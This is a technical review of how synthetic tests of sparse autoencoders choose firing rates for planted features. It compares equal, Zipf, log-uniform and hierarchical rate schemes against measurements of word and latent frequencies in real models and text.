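# Heavy-tailed feature frequencies in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders

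## Background: planted features, firing rates and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to split each activation into a few parts that a person can interpret. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of the model computes for one piece of text. Nobody knows the true parts of a real model's activations, so researchers also train SAEs on synthetic activations, which they build from parts they choose, and check whether the SAE recovers those parts. They must also choose how often each part occurs, which affects the result because an SAE that recovers nearly all the parts when they are equally common can miss more than half of them when a few are common and most are rare.

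### Why researchers take activations apart

Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a widely used explanation, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. The overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up some of every overlapping feature that is active at the same moment.

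Interference between features adds little to a network's loss when the features are rarely active, so feature frequency affects how the network stores them even before an SAE is trained. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

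If superposition is correct, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find that set. Classical dimension reduction cannot do this because it returns at most d directions, whereas an SAE can return many more. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers now use SAEs to explain the behaviour of vision and language models, to audit models and datasets for hidden biases, and to look for candidate factors in scientific and medical data. SAE dictionaries have become very large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), mentions one with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were in use.

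The true features of a real model are unknown, as is their number, so researchers judge these dictionaries by indirect scores, such as how well a verbal description predicts when a dictionary entry is active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with crucial components frozen at random values, or held close to them, and compared them with fully trained SAEs on real language-model activations. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, a test of whether changing one entry changes the model's output in the intended way. A good score on real activations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

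### Planting features

With synthetic data the experimenter holds the answer sheet. A program, the generator, draws each synthetic activation x as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ, with i running from 1 to m.

Each fᵢ is a unit vector with d entries that gives the direction of planted feature i. The switch bᵢ is a Bernoulli draw, equal to 1 with probability pᵢ, the feature's firing rate, and 0 otherwise. The magnitude cᵢ is positive and sets how strongly the feature fires. The number of planted features m exceeds d, so the data are in superposition. The firing rates sum to L0, the mean number of features active on a sample. Most generators pick the directions at random, which makes them nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Magnitudes vary more from paper to paper, though Korznikov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both draw them from a log-normal distribution.

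A case with d = 2 and m = 4 is small enough to work by hand. Let the directions be f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1), f₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and f₄ = (−0.8, 0.6), and the firing rates 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so that L0 is 1. For each feature the generator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and switches the feature on if the number falls below its rate. Suppose the draws are 0.15, 0.62, 0.08 and 0.77. Features 1 and 3 fire. With magnitudes c₁ = 1.0 and c₃ = 0.5 the sample is

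x = 1.0 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4).

The SAE receives only the pair (1.3, 0.4). Projecting it onto f₂ gives 0.4 even though feature 2 is inactive. This is interference, caused by the overlap between f₂ and f₃. Even a solver that knew all four directions could write the sample as a combination of two features in three ways: 1.0 f₁ + 0.5 f₃, 1.3 f₁ + 0.4 f₂, or roughly 1.83 f₁ + 0.67 f₄. In this case the planted combination, the first, has the smallest sum of coefficients (1.5, against 1.7 and 2.5), which suggests why a penalty on that sum can help. Sparse-coding theory, as Choi and colleagues summarise it, guarantees a unique answer when few enough features are active and their directions are distinct enough, a condition that four directions in a plane are far from meeting.

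An SAE also has to learn the directions, which takes many samples. A feature affects the data only when it fires, so the SAE gets more examples of features that fire more often. In 1,000 samples, feature 1 fires about 400 times and feature 4 about 100 times.

Synthetic activations are sums of fixed directions by construction, but real activations may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore treat their synthetic benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails even when the assumptions behind SAEs hold is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence that a design will work on one. They also concede that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features or the amount of superposition, because choosing them would require knowing a real model's true features.

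### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list z of w non-negative numbers, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = σ(E(x − v) + u)

x̂ = D z + v

E and D are learned matrices, u and v are learned offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. The w entries of z are the activations of the latents. Each latent's direction is its column in D, and these columns form a dictionary of width w. In a successful test, every planted direction fᵢ appears as a column of D, and that column's latent fires when feature i does.

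Training minimises a loss which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write in the general form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z) + α A.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S penalises activations that are not sparse, and A is an optional auxiliary term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive; λ and α set their weights. The loss has no term for the planted features. Training favours reconstructing activations from few latents, and the experimenter hopes that the SAE does this best by learning the planted features.

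The main designs differ in how they obtain sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: σ replaces negative values by zero, and S is the sum of the latent activations, so that training pushes weak activations down to zero.
- TopK: σ keeps the k largest values on each sample and zeroes the rest, with no need for a penalty.
- BatchTopK: σ keeps the largest values across a whole batch of samples, which fixes the average number of active latents and lets single samples have more or fewer.
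- JumpReLU: each latent learns a threshold of its own and passes a value on only above it, while the loss penalises the number of active latents.
- Matryoshka: the SAE usually selects latents as BatchTopK does, but nested portions of the dictionary (say, the first 128 latents, then the first 512) must each rebuild the activation alone, which favours common, general features in the early latents.
- Matching pursuit: there is no encoder; the algorithm picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder for k rounds.

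The L1 penalty shrinks activations, which matters when a test compares activations as well as directions. If a single latent has to reproduce a magnitude c under the loss (c − z)² + λz, the loss is smallest at z = c − λ/2, so the activation is too low even when the latent's direction is perfect.

Every design on the list except matching pursuit computes its latent activations in one pass through the encoder. Classical sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for each sample, which is slower but more accurate. Choi and colleagues measured the difference on planted features with equal firing rates. Their ReLU SAE learned 3,072 directions almost perfectly, but the correlation between its latent activations and the planted ones was only 0.833. Solving for the activations sample by sample with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.975. An SAE with the right dictionary can therefore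 still give inaccurate estimates of which features fired and how strongly.

### Head and tail

The generator's formula does not specify the rates pᵢ. The simplest choice is to give every planted feature the same rate. The usual alternative follows Zipf's law, known from word counts, in which the rate of the feature with rank i is proportional to i^(−a), where a is the Zipf exponent. The rates are equal at a = 0 and fall more steeply as a increases.

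Ten planted features with an L0 of 1 show the contrast. The Zipf rates below have a = 1.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Zipf rates | 0.341 | 0.171 | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

Both rows sum to 1, so the same number of features fire per sample on average. But in the second row the most frequent features (the head) account for most of the firings and the rarest (the tail) for few, though there is no sharp line between head and tail. An SAE that learned only the first three features would account for 30% of all firings under equal rates and 63% under the Zipf rates.

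The effect is larger with more than ten features, because the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest is m^a, where m is the number of features. With 10,000 features and the same exponent and L0, the most frequent feature fires on about one sample in ten and the rarest on about one in 98,000. The most frequent tenth of the features then produces about 76% of the firings. An SAE could miss the other nine tenths and still reconstruct much of the data, so a test with a long tail has to measure feature recovery separately from reconstruction.

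### From equal rates to heavy tails

Synthetic tests first used equal firing rates, partly because their generators descend from the Bernoulli-Gaussian model of the older dictionary-learning literature. Analyses of sparse coding commonly assume that every dictionary element is equally likely to be active. Elhage and colleagues allowed each synthetic feature its own sparsity but concentrated on the case where all features share one value. Those features could still differ in importance, a weight in the loss that might be 0.7 times as large for each feature as for the one before. When the researchers made all features identical, they explained that this case is easier to reason about and has fewer variables. They were studying how a small network stores features and trained no SAEs. The SAE loss has no importance weights, so a feature counts for more in it only by firing more often or more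 strongly.

Within months, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published an early test of SAEs on planted features with unequal firing rates. It appeared in 2022 as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted 512 features in 256 dimensions. They made the firing probability decay exponentially with the feature's index, then scaled all probabilities by a common factor so that five features were active on average. This distribution is skewed, but it is not a Zipf law, which falls as a power of the rank. In a side experiment with a different kind of autoencoder, they used equal probabilities.

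Conjecture's SAEs recovered the planted directions well, but the results on a small language model looked quite different. Conjecture listed several possible reasons, including that the decay had been too low, leaving too little variation in firing probability. They also expected that tests with more variable probabilities might need a better recovery score than theirs. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* later listed unequal feature frequency among the properties of natural language that synthetic data should reproduce.

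By 2026, heavy-tailed firing rates were standard in synthetic tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Zipf rates by default in their benchmark and kept constant rates as an option. Korznikov and colleagues tested both equal rates and log-uniform rates. For log-uniform rates, the generator draws the logarithms evenly between two limits, so the rates fall geometrically with rank. Choi and colleagues started with equal rates and raised the Zipf exponent in steps to 1.0.

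Some synthetic tests still use equal rates. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a generator that activates exactly five of 100 features on every sample, chosen uniformly at random, so each feature has a rate of 0.05. This simplification is defensible in a study of how a large constant offset in the activations affects an SAE, because unequal rates would add a second reason for latents to die. The argument for heavy tails is that they are more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite power laws in the frequencies of concepts in natural data, and Choi and colleagues cite the imbalance of concepts in web-scale training data. Of these groups, only Korznikov and colleagues cite the long-tailed activations that SAEs show on real models.

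## How often features fire in real models and real text

Nobody can count the true features of a language model, so evidence about how often they fire is indirect. Researchers can count words and concepts in text, which requires no SAE, or measure how often the latents of a trained SAE fire.

### Words, tokens and concepts

Word frequencies in large text collections follow Zipf's law with an exponent a close to 1. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) ranks this among the most robust regularities of natural language. Papers often describe the same law with a different exponent, 1 + 1/a, which applies to the number of words that have a given frequency. A law with a = 1 can therefore be reported with an exponent of 2. Using that 2 as the Zipf exponent in a generator makes feature rates fall much more steeply with rank. Among 10,000 features, the ratio of the highest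 rate to the lowest becomes 100 million instead of 10,000.

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that token frequencies follow a Zipfian curve with a long, sparse tail. To imitate such a tail in synthetic data, they used an exponent of 1.05 down to rank 40,000 and 30 beyond it, which makes frequencies fall very steeply after that rank. A million tokens are too few to check the exponent of 30, because under the 1.05 exponent the token at rank 40,000 appears about twice in the sample, and the counts beyond it are mostly twos, ones and zeros.

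Features also don't correspond one-to-one with words. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs on text-retrieval models and had a language model label the latents. About a third responded to a particular word regardless of context, about 10% to a narrow idea such as buying, and the majority to a broad topic such as archaeology. Word counts are therefore direct evidence of frequency for only about a third of these latents. Pooling many words into a topic, or splitting a word with several senses into several features, may change the exponent of the frequency distribution.

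The most extensive count of concepts cited here comes from captioned images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) searched five training sets, the largest with about 400 million image-text pairs, for 4,029 concepts drawn from 27 evaluation datasets. It counted a concept as present when the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. More than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. The frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets, so the skew is not specific to one web crawl.

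However, the two-thirds figure depends heavily on the list of concepts. Several of the evaluation datasets consist of bird species, car models or aircraft types, which adds rare concepts. But concepts too obscure for any evaluation dataset are missing, and the published plot leaves out concepts with a count of zero. Udandarao and colleagues show convincingly that concept frequencies have a long tail, but their counts don't establish whether the tail follows a power law, or with what exponent.

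### Firing rates of latents

SAE latents are closer than words to the features that a synthetic data generator has to imitate. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b. They measured firing rates on 100,000 unseen tokens and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the rank. In the middle of the range, the exponent was between 1.00 and 1.20, and slightly lower for the larger SAEs. R², the share of the variation explained by the line, was between 0.868 and 0.887. The rarest latents fired less often than a power law predicts.

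Simple counting noise does not explain that shortfall. In the largest SAE, which had 256 latents active per token, an exponent of 1 would give even the rarest latent about 30 firings in the sample. Clustering of firings within passages might explain part of the shortfall. At 512 tokens per passage, the longest length Peter and Søgaard used, 100,000 tokens make only about 200 passages, and a latent for an uncommon topic could easily fire in none of them.

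An earlier measurement gave nearly the same exponent and a closer fit. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed SAEs that OpenAI had released and fitted a Zipf-Mandelbrot law, in which the rate is proportional to (rank + β)^(−a). The R² was 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. For activations the size of GPT-2 small's, a was about 1.0 and β about 6.8.

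The offset β flattens the head of the frequency distribution, so the top latent fires only 1.13 times as often as the next one, instead of twice as often. Some flattening is unavoidable when many latents are active at once, because no latent can fire more than once per token. If frequencies in Peter and Søgaard's largest SAE followed an exponent of 1 from the first rank, the top latent would have to fire about 22 times on every token.

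Ayonrinde's rates also dropped below the curve past rank 20,000. Peter and Søgaard treat their drop as part of how features are organised, but Ayonrinde suggests a training failure in which rare latents receive few updates, become less useful, fire even less and eventually die. If that is right, a generator should not copy the drop. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Ayonrinde's paper, among other sources, for power laws in natural concepts, although Ayonrinde measured latents rather than concepts.

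The lowest exponents come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) measured slopes between ranks 100 and 10,000 of 0.74 for an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one with 32,000. They interpreted these slopes as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, so the raw slopes are the numbers to use. Their formula makes the rate proportional to rank^(−(1+α)), and slopes below 1 would make α negative.

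Michaud and colleagues also give an estimate, which they call highly speculative, that doesn't involve an SAE. The estimate assumes that a language model learns features in order of frequency and that its remaining loss comes from the features it has not learned. If rates fall as rank^(−a), with a above 1, the loss left after N features is proportional to N^(−(a−1)). The exponent of the model's scaling law, which relates its loss to its size, is then a − 1. Two published scaling laws have exponents of 0.07 and 0.34, which would put a at 1.07 or 1.34.

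The most recent measurements mainly concern the head of the distribution, meaning the features that fire most often. Clavié and colleagues compared latent frequencies in one of their SAEs, which has 32,768 latents, with word frequencies on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. The latent frequencies were roughly Zipfian, with a pronounced group of saturated latents at the top and then a less steep curve than that of words. On the same passages, SPLADE, a retrieval model trained to produce sparse features, had no such dominant group. The shape of the head therefore depends on the method as well as the text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE in which 10.18% of the latents fired more than 90% of the time.

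### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and most of the exponents above come from fitting such a line to sorted rates. But sorted rates always fall, and many smooth falling curves look nearly straight over a limited range. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested the common fitting methods on 10,000 values drawn from a power law with a known exponent of 2.5. Lines fitted to ordinary histograms gave exponents between 1.19 and 1.5, while lines fitted to ranked data gave 2.49 and 2.57.

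SAE researchers use ranked data, so their slopes may be reasonable summaries, but a good linear fit does not rule out other distributions. Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, testing whether the data could plausibly come from the fitted law, and comparing its likelihood with those of alternatives such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The SAE fits above rely on a slope or an R² instead of these steps.

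Song and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and counted the latents in each of five firing-rate bins. Each bin spans a factor of about 22. For comparison, the last three columns below show how the same number of latents would be distributed under three laws.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents counted | Power law, a = 1 | Log-uniform | Log-normal |
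|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 15,530 | 3,253 | 50 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 700 | 3,253 | 2,620 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 32 | 3,253 | 10,010 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 1 | 3,253 | 3,490 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0 | 3,253 | 95 |

As the firing rate decreases, the number of latents per bin rises and then falls. Under a power law, it would grow by the same factor with every step down in rate, and log-uniform rates would fill all the bins equally. A log-normal with a median of about 300 firings per million tokens and a standard deviation of 1.77 in the natural logarithm comes close to the actual counts, except in the two outer bins. A power law does not fit well even when confined to the more frequent latents, because the count grows 108-fold from the top bin to the next and less than threefold after that.

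Yet the same log-normal would look like a power law on a rank plot. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, a least-squares line fitted to it gives an exponent of about 1.2 and an R² of about 0.96, above the 0.868 to 0.887 that Peter and Søgaard report for firing rates. Log-uniform rates give an R² of about 0.82 over the same ranks, even though they fall geometrically with rank. An R² of 0.87 or 0.88 is therefore little reason to prefer a power law.

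A log-normal can also explain why the two Gemma Scope SAEs have different slopes. Its curve gets steeper as features get rarer, and ranks 100 to 10,000 extend much further into the rare end in a dictionary of 16,000 latents than in one of 32,000. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the average slope over those ranks is 0.73 in the smaller dictionary and 0.58 in the larger, almost exactly what Michaud and colleagues measured. A single power law would give both SAEs the same slope. Two SAEs are too few to establish that the frequencies are log-normal, but they show how much a published exponent can depend on the range of ranks used to fit it.

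### The features that SAEs miss

The main objection to these latent counts is that they include only the features an SAE has found, and the missing ones are probably not a random sample. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. The larger SAEs had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. A small SAE therefore misses rare features that a larger one would include, and even the largest may miss rarer ones. Peng and colleagues do not establish the true distribution, and they mention a power law only as something one might expect. The firing rates of the features an SAE does find may also be distorted. Michaud and colleagues point out that a specific latent can take over some of a general latent's firings, that one latent can represent a combination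 of features, and that several latents can split a single multidimensional feature.

Counts of words and concepts avoid this problem because they do not depend on an SAE. They are also heavily skewed, so SAE training is unlikely to be the source of the skew. They are weaker evidence for a particular exponent, since features need not have an exponent near 1 just because words do. The problem matters most for the tail. Missed features and undertrained latents would both make the measured tail end too early, so the drop measured with SAEs is a poor estimate of the true drop. Text counts cannot replace that estimate, because which words or concepts a model represents as separate features cannot be inferred from these counts.

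### Which exponents and shapes remain plausible

For the middle ranks, Zipf exponents from about 0.6 to 1.3 are consistent with the evidence. Values near 1 have the most support, from words, from OpenAI's SAEs and from Peter and Søgaard's. The head should be flatter than a pure power law, as with Ayonrinde's offset of about 7. For latents, a log-normal with a standard deviation between about 1.2 and 1.8 in the natural logarithm is at least as well supported. Log-uniform rates are a cruder approximation, but they also spread features over several orders of magnitude. None of these measurements support equal rates. In Song and colleagues' SAE, the 33 most frequent latents each fire more than 10,000 times as often as any of the 127 rarest. The shape of the far tail is unsettled, so a test whose result depends on the rarest features needs at least two versions, one in which the power law continues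 to the last rank and one in which the rates drop away sooner.

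## Setting the firing rates in a generator

A generator needs a firing rate for each of its m planted features. Measurements on real models narrow down the shape of the distribution but not its overall level, which published tests set in different ways. Two tests can both use Zipf rates and still differ more than a hundredfold in how often their rarest feature fires.

### Equal, linear and random rates

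If all m planted features fire at the same rate, that rate is p = L0/m. Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with an L0 of 20, so each feature fires at a rate of 0.00625. Choi and colleagues keep L0 at 60 and plant between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, so the rate falls from 0.0195 to 0.0049 as the number of features grows. Equal rates are unrealistic but useful as a control, because every feature supplies about the same number of examples and an average recovery score does not mix well-sampled features with poorly sampled ones.

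Both groups switch each feature on independently, so the number of active features varies from sample to sample. With 12,288 features and a mean L0 of 60, the standard deviation of this number is 7.7, and most samples have between 45 and 75 active features. In its main experiments, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) instead activates exactly three of 16 features on every sample, so each feature fires at a rate of 3/16. A fixed count suits a TopK SAE, which also has a fixed number of active latents.

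SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, offers two further options. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data* describes them as a linear decrease from a maximum to a minimum rate, and uniform random draws between the same two limits. Either way the average rate is halfway between the limits, so

L0 ≈ m (p_max + p_min)/2.

Linear and random rates cannot produce a long tail in sparse data. With 16,384 features and rates between 0.0005 and 0.4, L0 would be about 3,280. To lower L0 to 34 with the same minimum, the maximum must be about 0.0037, only seven times the minimum. A generator with these rates can therefore be used to test whether mild inequality matters, but not what happens to features in a long tail.

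### Zipf rates scaled to a chosen L0

Choi and colleagues use the most transparent heavy-tailed recipe. They assign each planted feature a rank r at random and set

p = min(1, C r^(−a)), with C = L0 / Σ r^(−a),

where the sum runs over all m ranks. C is the constant that makes the rates add up to the chosen L0, and the minimum stops any rate from exceeding 1. They use exponents of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, always with a target L0 of 60, and draw a million samples for each setting.

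The largest case in Choi and colleagues' work has 12,288 features. At a = 1.0 the sum of 1/r over all ranks is 9.994, so C = 60/9.994 = 6.004. The rarest feature has a rate of 6.004/12,288 = 0.000489 and fires about 489 times in a million samples. For the six most common features, the formula gives rates of 6.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0006. The generator clips all six to 1, so these features are always on. Choi and colleagues compute C before this clipping and do not correct it afterwards, so the true L0 is 51.3, which is 8.7 below the intended 60.

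| Zipf exponent a | C | Firings of the rarest feature per million samples | Features always on | True L0 | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0049 | 4,883 | 0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.272 | 2,458 | 0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.123 | 1,541 | 1 | 59.9 | 64.0 |
| 1.0 | 6.004 | 489 | 6 | 51.3 | 45.8 |

The last column uses the log-normal magnitudes of Choi and colleagues, whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. An independent feature with rate p and magnitude c contributes a variance of

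p E[c²] − p² (E[c])²,

where E[c] is about 1.03 and E[c²] about 1.13. The second term is negligible for rare features but cancels most of the first when p is close to 1. An always-on feature mainly adds a constant to the activations, which the SAE's offset can absorb. Only the fluctuation in its magnitude remains, and that contributes about as much variance as a feature that fires on 6.5% of samples.

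Clipping begins when L0 exceeds Σ r^(−a). For 12,288 features, this limit is about 220 at a = 0.5, 53 at a = 0.7 and 10 at a = 1.0. A generator with a pure Zipf law of exponent 1 and a realistic L0 will therefore nearly always have some features that fire on every sample.

The number of features also affects the firing rates. With 3,072 features and a = 1.0, the rarest one fires about 2,270 times per million samples, nearly five times as often as with 12,288, and the true L0 is 48.9. Varying m at fixed L0 therefore changes how rare the features are as well as how many there are. This is true even when all features fire at equal rates, since with four times as many features, each fires a quarter as often.

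### Log-uniform rates

Korznikov and colleagues draw the base-10 logarithm of each rate evenly between −5.5 and −1.2, so rates range from 0.0000032 to 0.063. Their average is

(p_max − p_min) / ln(p_max/p_min) = 0.00637,

and 3,200 features give an expected L0 of 20.4. No clipping is necessary because the highest rate is far below 1. The draws do introduce some chance variation: L0 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 across random sets of rates, which an experimenter can avoid by spacing the logarithms evenly instead of drawing them.

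The rarest feature in this log-uniform recipe fires about three times per million samples, compared with 489 for the rarest feature in the steepest Zipf setting of Choi and colleagues. Half of the log-uniform features fire less often than that Zipf feature, and more than a third fire fewer than 100 times per million samples. However, the head is less dominant, since the most frequent tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of firings, compared with 73% in the Zipf setting. "More heavy-tailed" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean either that the head is more dominant or that the tail is rarer.

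At such low rates, a feature may never fire in the data if the sample is too small. A feature with a rate of 0.0000032 has about a 4% chance of never firing in a million samples. To expect 500 firings from it, an experimenter needs about 158 million samples.

### Zipf laws over groups, or with a fixed number active

The Zipf laws of Song and colleagues, including the two-phase law described earlier, apply to clusters of features instead of single features. In the simpler version, the generator has 800 features in ten clusters of 80. For each sample it picks one cluster, with probability proportional to rank^(−a), and then activates eight features from that cluster. Each feature's rate is therefore a tenth of its cluster's probability, and all 80 features in a cluster share the same rate. At a = 1.0, rates run from 0.034 to 0.0034. This exponent is similar to that of Choi and colleagues, but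 the ratio of highest to lowest rate is only 10, where an unclipped law over 800 single features would give 800. Song and colleagues also try exponents of 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, and the ratio reaches only 100 at 2.0.

Clusters also tie frequency to co-occurrence. At a = 1.0, two features from the rarest cluster fire together about 26 times as often as independent features with the same rates would, compared with 2.6 times for the most frequent cluster. If an SAE recovers the rare clusters badly, this co-occurrence may be part of the reason, along with their low rates.

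The two-phase version has 50,000 clusters of eight features, 400,000 features in all. The probability of the cluster of rank r is proportional to (r + 5)^(−1.05) up to rank 40,000 and to r^(−30) beyond it. Each sample activates all eight features of one cluster, so the generator tests the recovery of groups more than that of single features.

The steep second phase hardly affects training. If the two parts of the law meet at rank 40,000, a cluster at that rank has a probability of about 0.0000022, so it should appear about 0.2 times in the 100,000 training examples that Song and colleagues use. The expected count already falls below one at about rank 9,600, and four fifths of the clusters are rarer than that. All the clusters beyond rank 40,000 together contribute only about 300 examples, so an exponent of 5 or 100 instead of 30 would make little difference.

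In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues apply a Zipf law with a = 1.0 while still activating exactly K features per sample. They weight both a feature's chance of selection and its magnitude by rank. Selecting a fixed number of features makes the firing rates less unequal than the weights. For example, if a generator draws three of 16 features one after another, without replacement and with weights of 1/r, the most frequent feature is active on about 69% of samples and the rarest on about 6.5%, a ratio of about 11 instead of 16. An experimenter who wants a fixed count and exact Zipf rates has to solve for the weights or measure the rates afterwards.

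The weighting of magnitudes is a bigger problem for a test of firing rates. A rare feature with firing rate p and magnitude c contributes roughly p c² to the variance. If both p and c are proportional to 1/r, where r is the feature's rank, this contribution falls as r^(−3), and the first of 16 features contributes about 4,000 times as much as the last. With equal magnitudes, the factor would be 16. Because rare features in this generator are also weak, its results cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

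### Rates between two limits in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the firing rates in their benchmark with a Zipf exponent of 0.5, a maximum rate of 0.4 and a minimum of 0.0005. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. These choices determine L0, which comes to about 34.

These numbers do not fit a pure power law. A pure power law starting at 0.4 with an exponent of 0.5 would end at 0.4/√16,384 = 0.0031, six times the stated minimum, and its rates would add up to 102. The paper describes the rates as proportional to rank^(−a) and "scaled to lie in" the range, but neither the paper nor the SAELens documentation gives the scaling formula. The scaling is also unclear in Decode Research's small example, which has 16 features, an exponent of 1.0 and limits of 0.5 and 0.01, because a pure power law starting at 0.5 would end at 0.031.

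One natural candidate is a straight-line stretch of the power law onto the range:

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) (r^(−a) − m^(−a)) / (1 − m^(−a)).

For the benchmark, the stretched rate at rank r is roughly 0.403 r^(−0.5) − 0.0026. The subtraction barely affects the head, but it makes the tail much steeper. Between the middle rank and the last, the rate falls from 0.0018 to 0.0005, as it would under a power law with an exponent of about 1.85. The stretched rates add up to 59. Another candidate, a pure power law with the exponent raised to 0.69 so that it connects the two limits, gives rates that add up to 25. Neither sum matches the published L0 of 34, but the benchmark also arranges its features in a hierarchy, which changes how often they fire.

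### How parent-child gating lowers the rates

In the benchmark's hierarchy, a child feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", is active. The generator first draws every feature at its own rate, then switches off any child whose parent is off. If a parent has a rate of 0.2 and a child 0.05, the child fires only when both draws succeed, so its effective rate is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The reduction compounds with depth. In a chain of four features with rates of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the last would fire on 0.00002 of samples, a thousandth of its nominal rate.

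Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compensate by dividing the child's sampling rate by the parent's rate. The child in the first example is drawn at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and 0.2 × 0.25 gives the intended 0.05. Each parent's rate is corrected in the same way, so a child's rate needs correcting only for its immediate parent. The division never produces a sampling rate above 1, because the generator fills the trees from the top level down in decreasing order of frequency, so no child is more frequent than its parent.

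Siblings in the benchmark are also mutually exclusive. If several fire at once, the generator keeps one at random and switches off the rest. To offset this, it multiplies a child's sampling rate by

1 + Σ p_j / p_parent,

where the sum runs over the child's siblings. Take a parent with a rate of 0.2 and four children with intended rates of 0.02. The first correction raises their sampling rates to 0.1, and the second multiplies these by 1.3, to 0.13. The effective rate comes out at 0.0214, or 7% too high. Without the second correction it would be 0.0172, or 14% too low. The formula overshoots here because it counts every clash as a loss, although a child wins about half of its clashes with a single sibling.

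Whatever correction is applied, siblings' combined firing rate cannot exceed their parent's rate if at most one sibling is active at a time. If a parent has a rate of 0.2, its four children can average at most 0.05. Under a pure Zipf law with four children per parent, children deep in the tree have ranks about four times their parent's, so their combined rate should be 4 × 4^(−a) times the parent's. This exceeds the parent's rate whenever a is below 1, and at a = 0.5 it is twice as high. Decode Research warns that full compensation may be impossible, especially with mutually exclusive children.

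Each level of a tree can fire at most as often in total as the level above it, which helps identify the scaling formula. The benchmark has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root, and they hold 10,880 features in total. In the benchmark's documentation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an L0 of about 34, and about 25 for the 4,096 most frequent features. The exponent of 0.69 is ruled out because it would limit L0 to about 22. The straight-line stretch gives both reported figures when the published corrections are applied level by level. The benchmark therefore very probably uses the stretch, though only the library's code can confirm this.

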